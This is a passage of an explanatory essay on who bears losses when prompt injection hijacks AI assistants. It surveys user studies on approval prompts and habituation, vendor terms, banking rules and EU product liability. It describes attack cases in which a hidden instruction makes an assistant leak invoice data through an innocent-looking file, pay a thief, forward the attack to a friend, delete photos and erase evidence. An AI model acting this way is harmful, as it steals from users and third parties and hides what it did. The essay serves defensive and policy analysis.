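The loss can be small for someone like Maria. Under strict limits, her assistant could still sort her mail, look up orders and draft replies for her to send. If she gets ten routine messages a day and needs 20 seconds to check and send each draft, this would take her a little over three minutes a day. Someone who wants the assistant to answer customers overnight would lose most of what they are paying for.

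## What studies of users show about warnings, approvals and blame

When a vendor limits what its assistant may do alone, the user has to approve the rest. Official advice gives users further duties. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for example, tells organisations to require explicit approval before an assistant sends external email or deletes data, and to teach staff to spot suspicious phrases such as "ignore instructions". If users can make these judgements reliably, it is fair to hold them partly responsible when they don't. Researchers have tested how well people make such judgements, first on phones and browsers and more recently with assistants.

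### App permissions and browser warnings

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow. Most survey respondents said they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had done so.

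Browser warnings worked much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing sites. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about faulty website certificates, but 70.2% of Chrome's. Design matters too, since the share of people who heeded Chrome's certificate warning rose from 37% to 62% after Google redesigned it.

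A browser checks a list of known bad sites, so its phishing warnings are almost always right, and they advise the user to leave. An assistant, however, asks the user to approve ordinary actions, nearly all of them harmless, and usually gives no advice. If the vendor's software could tell which requests were malicious, it could block them without asking.

### How well people supervise an assistant

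In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. In the email task, the assistant sent private information to an attacker and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

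When the system showed a single disclaimer at the start, only 8.6% of users noticed anything wrong. A reminder next to every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious raised it only to 25%. Just 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. Some of the attacks left little for a user to see, so these figures don't prove that users were careless.

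An approval request at least shows the user the next action, but this may not be enough to reveal a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to send an auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note leads the assistant to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

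In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those who saw a fuller screen, which repeated the user's original instruction and explained how the assistant had made the file, approved 24.2%. With the fuller screen, the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. A plain log of the same facts in time order did nearly as well as the fuller screen, and the difference could be chance. Because half the requests were malicious, the volunteers also had a reason to stay alert that Maria does not have.

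People can also approve too much when nobody is attacking them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

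| Action outside the user's request | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
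| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed most decisions. When asked, they usually said yes. In this group, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because the last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", and because Yan added participants to the group that set its own rules after random assignment had ended. Some approvals were sensible, since a traveller may well want the assistant to call the airport. But asking to read bank transactions to help with a travel budget is the kind of plausible request an attacker would imitate.

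Supervision has some value. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people avoided manipulative website designs better when they watched an agent use the screen than when they did the tasks themselves, although their attention narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked agents' programming work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, whether or not they had caught the defects.

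### Habituation

People react less to something that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Approval requests are almost always harmless, so people almost never gain anything by reading them and learn to click without reading.

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts, and an earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they consider the question properly.

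Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

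Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval prompts with its own product, and the testers were not risking real projects. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, habituation would produce a fall like the one from 17% to 5%, and the setting was equally artificial at both points. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers and small teams. A vendor that has concluded that people approve dangerous actions by reflex has a weak case for blaming a customer who does so.

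Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

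### What it would cost to check everything

Suppose Maria gets 50 approval requests a day, or 18,250 a year, and one of the year's requests is malicious. Approving it would cost her $2,000. She can approve everything without looking, or spend 33 seconds on each request and catch the malicious one 76% of the time, as the volunteers did with the fuller screen. The 33 seconds and the 76% come from Hossain and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

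Time spent checking: 18,250 × 33 seconds ≈ 167 hours a year

Expected saving: 0.76 × $2,000 = $1,520 a year

Saving per hour: $1,520 ÷ 167 ≈ $9

Checking every request is worthwhile only if an hour of Maria's time is worth less than about $9. If she values it at $20, the loss would have to exceed $4,400 for checking to be worthwhile. The 76% figure is also optimistic for someone who sees one attack a year. If habituation reduced it to 5% and she still spent 33 seconds on each request, each hour of checking would save her about 60 cents. Approving everything without reading may therefore be a reasonable decision, even though it looks careless afterwards.

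The result is very different if the assistant asks for approval only twice a day, about actions such as sending a document to a stranger, and the malicious request is among them. Maria would then spend under seven hours a year answering requests and save about $227 for each hour. She would probably also be more attentive. The number of requests depends mostly on the vendor, which decides what the assistant can do without asking and what the software blocks.

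Maria's calculation also leaves out her customers' losses, which she, like the vendor, has too little reason to prevent.

### What people say about trust and blame

Before the tasks began, Li and colleagues asked their 303 participants to rate their trust in AI systems to complete tasks accurately on a five-point scale, and 97% expressed moderate to high trust. Three-quarters said they often checked an AI's output, and about as many felt confident they could spot problems, yet very few noticed the attacks. The participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, were mostly under 35 and well educated, and 39% worked in technical jobs, so they should have been better prepared than the average user. The trust question covered only accuracy, and someone who trusts an assistant to write a good letter may not trust it with a bank account.

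The people in Yan's experiment felt in control whichever system they used, although some systems let through many more unrequested actions than others. A vendor that relied on satisfaction surveys would conclude that all the systems worked equally well. Yan ran the study without funding from an institution or employer.

The best evidence on blame comes from asking people to judge made-up stories. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited British and American participants through Prolific. In one story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much the AI and the user were each to blame, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. In another version, where the user ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and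 87 for the user.

Another group read a story in which the AI again chose to hack the accounts, but the developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. They gave the developer and the AI similar scores for causing the loss. Ratings of the user were significantly lower than in the version that did not mention a developer, while ratings of the AI were almost the same. People may therefore blame the user more when they are asked only about the user and the assistant than when they are reminded that a company built the assistant.

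These results don't fully apply to Maria's case, because in all the stories the developer had plainly been careless and no outsider had deceived the AI. Participants could also blame the AI itself, which has no money to compensate anyone, so a high blame score for the AI doesn't show which person or company people would want to pay.

### The case against excusing users

A defender of the vendors can reply that Maria chose to link her mailbox to save time, and that it would be odd for her to keep the benefit while somebody else bears every loss. Many users also remove protections deliberately. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Most people in the browser study heeded clear warnings about malicious sites, so someone who ignores a clear warning can't always claim to have been unable to follow it. If the vendor refunded every loss, users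 would have even less reason to read warnings and prompts.

This argument is fair when a user reads a plain warning, turns on a mode that lets the assistant act without approval, and loses money as a result. It is weaker when the vendor has advertised thousands of connectors and made the safer setting so tiresome that people predictably abandon it. It doesn't apply to Maria's customers, who gained nothing from her assistant.

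### Choices users can and cannot make well

Users have the best chance of protecting themselves with decisions that they make once, that have obvious consequences, and that the software then enforces. One example is not connecting a bank account. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love an assistant's help but trusts none on sale with his email, banking details or health records. Maria could also remove connectors she no longer uses.

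In Yan's experiment, rules set in advance to "never" blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. When a rule was set to "ask", people approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions referred to them. But people set only 16 of the 140 rules to "never". For private information, 10 of 35 people chose "never". A vendor could help by refusing the most dangerous kinds of access by default, so that people would have to choose to allow it.

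Even a good choice may protect a user less than it seems to. If Maria had refused to link her bank account, the thief could still have taken the bank statement from her mailbox. To prevent that, she would have had to deny the assistant access to her mail, and so give up most of what she wanted it for.

Maria also has no practical way to tell whether a connector's latest update is safe, whether a false account number has got into the assistant's memory, or whether an ordinary-looking attachment contains data she wanted to keep private. The vendor is better placed to check these. If the loss should fall on whoever can most easily prevent it, Maria is a reasonable candidate when she links a bank account despite a plain warning, but a poor one when she approves a convincing request on a busy morning.

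## Who bears the loss under current law and contracts

### What users agree to

The vendors' contracts put nearly all of the loss on the user, including losses the user could not have prevented. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users of dots responsible for the assistant's actions, the content it shares and the payments it makes. Users must also set suitable limits, review its actions, watch their accounts and take up any payment errors with their bank. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates these duties to September 30, the day after OpenAI announced dots. Users connect third-party apps at their own risk, and OpenAI tells them it has not verified those apps.

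Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything Claude does on the user's behalf. They also advise against relying on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, but checking an email after it has been sent is too late. Microsoft uses "Actions" the same way for Copilot, and Office Watch reports that customers are responsible for those too.

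Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, according to its page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google calls monitoring the most important protection, even though it warns on the same page that hidden instructions could make Gemini send a user's emails to an outsider without the user knowing. The retailer Target also makes customers pay for an AI shopping assistant's mistakes under its terms, according to de Boer's *Target Makes Customers Pay When AI Shopping Assistants Make Errors*.

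Even if a vendor owes a user compensation, its terms limit the amount. The table uses Anthropic's consumer terms, Google's US terms (2026), and the OpenAI *Terms of Use* (2026) that apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| Vendor | Most it will pay | Free user | User who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
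| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

All three companies offer their services "as is", without a warranty, so a user has to show that the vendor owes them something before the liability cap matters. Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence.

For small losses, the main obstacle is bringing a case rather than the cap. In the invented mass hack, each user lost $50, which is below every cap in the table, but few people would start a legal case over that amount. OpenAI's users must take disputes to individual arbitration or a small claims court unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days, and they may not join a class action. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, arbitrators hear them in batches of up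 to 50, so 100,000 such claims would make at least 2,000 batches. Google's American terms send disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

These clauses apply only as far as the law allows. California's Civil Code, for instance, bars companies from using contracts to escape responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so Maria's agreement with her vendor does not bind her bank or her friends.

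### Shared responsibility

In a June 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum calls the security of AI agents a shared responsibility. In the Forum's account, model developers work on resistance to prompt injection, and the companies that offer agents restrict access, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. Shops and websites may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Users decide how much access to grant, and the Forum notes that the possible damage grows with that access.

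This is a sensible way to divide the work because each party gets tasks it can perform, but it does not settle who should pay when several parties do their tasks badly. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum warned that when many people contribute to a computer system, each can point to somebody else after a failure, and people may blame the computer itself. She also objected that software companies claimed the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability.

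The developer can blame the vendor for granting too much access, the vendor can blame a connector, and the connector's owner can blame the model. While they argue, the user bears the loss, as the contracts provide. But courts have long handled shared blame through joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. That party must then recover the others' shares. Shared duties leave victims uncompensated only where the law has no such rule or a contract avoids it.

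### Getting the $2,000 back from the bank

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes Maria's assistant send $2,000 from her personal bank account to a thief. She usually has the best chance of recovering the money from her bank, because payment law gives her rights against the bank that the assistant vendor's terms cannot take away.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect customers against unauthorised transfers. A bank must refund a transfer if somebody else made it without the customer's authority and she got no benefit from it. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and it can't make her pay more because she was careless. She loses nothing if nobody stole her card or password and she reports the payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

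However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who takes more than the customer allowed. The customer bears the whole loss unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person. Maria's bank could argue that she gave her login to an assistant, which then paid the wrong person. Maria could reply that an assistant is not a person, and that the thief caused the transfer without her authority. The commentary protects customers when a thief obtains a card or login by fraud, but Maria's thief never had her login.

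The text of Regulation E does not settle who bears the loss. ConductAtlas likewise finds that liability for unwanted purchases by agents is not clearly divided among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer.

Maria's position would be worse if she had approved the payment when the assistant asked. The payment would then be her own, and Regulation E does not cover payments that customers are tricked into making. It also does not cover business accounts. If the money came from the shop's account, American commercial law would generally leave the loss with Maria, provided the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure that she had agreed to.

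In Britain, having approved the payment could help Maria get her money back. Since October 7, 2024, banks there have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The customer may have to bear the first £100, and the bank can refuse the claim if she was grossly negligent. The scheme includes very small businesses, so it might cover the shop's account too. If Maria approved a £2,000 transfer because the assistant described the thief as a supplier, she would probably get at least £1,900 back.

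If the assistant paid without asking Maria, the fraudster deceived software, and the scheme may not apply because it covers deceived customers. Maria would then have to rely on the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. The bank might argue that she authorised the payment when she gave the assistant access. If it won that argument and the scheme did not apply, she would get nothing. A court or regulator would probably try to avoid that result, but the wording of the rules does not prevent it.

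EU law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, normally by the end of the next business day. The customer bears the loss if she was grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that giving an assistant the login to a bank account is grossly negligent. But if the bank did not ask for strong authentication, such as a password and a one-time code, she owes nothing unless she took part in the fraud. An assistant that can fetch the code from her mailbox might pass that check for a thief, which would weaken her claim to a refund.

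### Suing the vendor in the United States

If the bank refuses, Maria could sue the vendor for negligence. She would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her loss. The vendor could say that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection. But according to Rescorla, current best practice is to assume that a model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Maria's lawyer could therefore argue that the software should not have let an email trigger a payment to an unknown account, without having to show that a better filter would have caught the injection.

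A second obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses such as Maria's $2,000. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved away and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

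States apply the rule differently. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen employees' personal data from a hospital company's computers and used it to file false tax returns in their names. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the employees sue because the company had a duty, independent of any contract, to protect the data. Users of an assistant could make a similar argument, though they have usually accepted terms that disclaim liability for negligence.

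Product liability would not necessarily solve this problem. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the claim that Character.AI's chatbot app was defectively designed. That case concerned a teenager's death, so the economic loss rule was not an issue. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide and void contract terms that waive users' rights under it.

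Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A vendor can still argue that the thief caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that Maria was partly to blame. Utah adopted a similar rule for consumer-protection cases in 2024.

The Federal Trade Commission could also act against the vendor. It can treat poor security as an unfair practice if the harm to consumers is substantial, actual or likely, not reasonably avoidable by them, and not outweighed by the benefits. An appeals court confirmed this power over data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). A vendor might argue that users could have avoided the harm by reading approval requests, but the evidence on how people handle such requests would help the FTC respond.

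An FTC case mostly changes what a company does in the future. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it much harder for the agency to win refunds, although companies can still agree to pay in a settlement. After hackers took over Ring home cameras, the company's settlement paid about $5.6 million to 117,000 customers, or roughly $48 each.

### Product liability in the EU

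The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability, so the vendors' liability caps do not apply to it.

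A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that matter for safety and how the product works with other products connected to it. The manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control and for failing to supply security updates. If a defect and a hacker together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, though the victim's own carelessness can reduce it.

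Vendors might argue that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented. The directive's defence based on the state of scientific knowledge covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, and researchers have known about prompt injection for years. It is less clear whether people are entitled to expect an assistant to resist an attack that no vendor can reliably stop. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, but courts have yet to decide how much security an assistant needs.

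The directive does not cover most of the money at stake here. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss and privacy violations do not trigger liability by themselves. Since the $2,000 left Maria's account without anyone damaging her property or data, she almost certainly cannot claim it from the vendor under the directive. She could claim the cost of restoring private photographs that the assistant had deleted, but not the shop's files, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work.

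The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a connector could qualify, but a company that builds the connector into a commercial assistant would be responsible for the result. An assistant offered without a fee can still count as commercial, for example if the vendor uses personal data for advertising.

Vendors launched several assistants in autumn 2026, before the new rules' start date, and keep changing them. An update that is a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, but it is unclear how large a change to a model or its permissions has to be to qualify.

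Maria might do better under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, under which people can claim compensation for both financial and non-financial harm from a violation. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful hack does not prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. Maria would still have to show that the vendor failed to protect her personal data and that this failure led to the payment.

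The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led an AI system to cause harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software that people download or use online. Even if it did, Maria's stolen £2,000 would not count as property damage under the Act. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has been reviewing the product liability rules since 2025.

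### Security duties before anyone sues

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software and connected devices. Under its timetable, companies have had to report certain problems since September 11, 2026, and the main design duties apply from December 11, 2027. The act covers an assistant's phone app and the online services the app needs to work, but it may not cover an assistant that runs only as a website.

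A company must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, send more detail within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users, which would help with thefts that victims cannot trace themselves. But the duty does not cover a flaw that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it, so vendors can still pay many bug bounties without telling customers.

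From December 2027, products will also need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a design that limits the damage from an attack. They must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. Taken literally, this requirement could rule out every assistant that reads mail from strangers and can act on it, because attackers can exploit all of them to some degree. But the Act ties its requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, so regulators may accept an assistant that greatly restricts what a manipulated model can do.

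Companies that break the main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Victims do not receive the fines. But if a claimant under the Product Liability Directive shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

### What the friend can claim

Suppose Maria's assistant also forwards the malicious message to her friend Tom. His assistant reads it, sends $500 to the thief and deletes his family photographs. Tom can ask his bank to refund the $500 under the same rules as Maria, but as in her case, it is unclear whether he authorised the payment.

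Tom never agreed to Maria's contract, so its liability cap and arbitration clause do not bind him. He cannot enforce the contract either, and Google's terms explicitly exclude rights for other people. His own vendor's terms do apply to him, and if Maria uses the same vendor, the company may argue that the terms he accepted cover his whole claim.

In the United States, Tom would have to persuade a court that Maria's vendor owed a duty to strangers its assistant might contact. The worm experiments since 2024 would help him show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The economic loss rule would probably make it hard to recover the $500. He has a better argument for the photographs, but American courts disagree about whether deleting data damages property.

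His claim for the photographs is strongest in the EU, provided the new directive covers both assistants. If defects in both caused the loss, he can claim all of it from either vendor, which must then seek a contribution from the other. If he can restore the photographs from a free backup, he may have no financial loss. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets him claim for damaged files from the company that supplied his own assistant if it failed to use reasonable care, but not from Maria's vendor.

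Tom could also sue Maria. He would have to show that she was careless, perhaps by switching off every approval request. The economic loss rule could protect her too. In California she could not defend herself by saying that the assistant acted on its own, because AB 316 also applies to people who use AI. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

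Maria might have to pay even if the claim is brought against the vendor. Anthropic's terms require the user to cover the company's costs and losses from claims related to her use of the service or Claude's actions. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, which might include Maria's shop. Google also requires it only of businesses and organisations, and only for unlawful use or a breach of its terms. Courts tend to read such clauses narrowly, and one might well refuse to make a consumer pay for the vendor's own negligence. But a user who has read the clause may hesitate to suggest that a friend sue the vendor.

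### Four ways to allocate the loss

Strict liability would make vendors refund losses from hijacked assistants even if they had not been careless. Maria would not have to argue about which defence was reasonable in a particular month. The vendor could spread the cost over all its users. If one user in 10,000 lost $2,000 each year, refunding them all would cost 20 cents per user. If one in 100 did, refunds would cost $20 per user, which would give the vendor a good reason to redesign the assistant.

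The bank could refund the customer first and then recover the money from the vendor. EU law already works this way when a licensed service that starts payments for customers is responsible for an unauthorised payment. Under payment rules that the EU's Parliament and Council provisionally agreed in November 2025, online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would also have to repay banks for some frauds.

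The best objection to strict liability is that it invites false claims. A dishonest user could email a malicious instruction to himself from another address, let his assistant pay an accomplice and demand a refund. This would look like a real attack in the vendor's logs. Vendors could investigate large or repeated claims and exclude people who took part in the fraud, but investigating a $200 claim may cost more than paying it.

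Under a negligence rule with a safe harbour, vendors would be liable only for carelessness, and following a recognised security standard would protect them. Ohio has offered businesses such a defence against some data-breach claims since 2018. With a safe harbour, a vendor knows what it has to do, and a small company can plan for that more easily than for an unpredictable lawsuit. The standard could, for example, require limits on payments to new recipients, which would have stopped this theft however the thief had worded the email.

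When a vendor has met the standard and an attack still succeeds, Maria bears the whole loss. A standard that required only filters would also have protected vendors whose filters failed against the first adaptive attack. Large vendors would have the experts and a strong motive to influence whoever writes the standard.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone can pay when the vendor is a start-up. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed it, together with strict liability, for operators of high-risk AI systems. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. With a similar rule for assistants, Tom would not have to work out which company's model, filter or connector had failed.

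Insurance for vendors is hard to price because nobody has reliable figures on hijacked assistants, whereas motor insurers have records of millions of accidents. A mass hack would also bring many claims at once, so insurers would probably charge high premiums or set a low limit on payouts. High premiums would hurt small vendors most, even careful ones. The government could cover losses above a certain amount, but taxpayers would then bear part of the risk that vendors create.

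The argument for letting contracts decide who bears the loss is that users want different things. Someone who only wants help with a calendar may prefer a cheap assistant with no guarantee, while a shopkeeper might pay extra for one whose vendor reimburses stolen money. A vendor confident in its security could advertise such a guarantee, much as card networks promise customers more protection than the law requires. It would have to price the risk, and customers could compare vendors' prices.

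So far, the terms give customers little to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all make the user responsible for the assistant's actions, and paying OpenAI $20 a month for a year raises its liability cap by only $140. Tom's position is an even bigger problem for this approach, because he had no part in Maria's contract, so neither she nor her vendor had to pay him for taking the risk.
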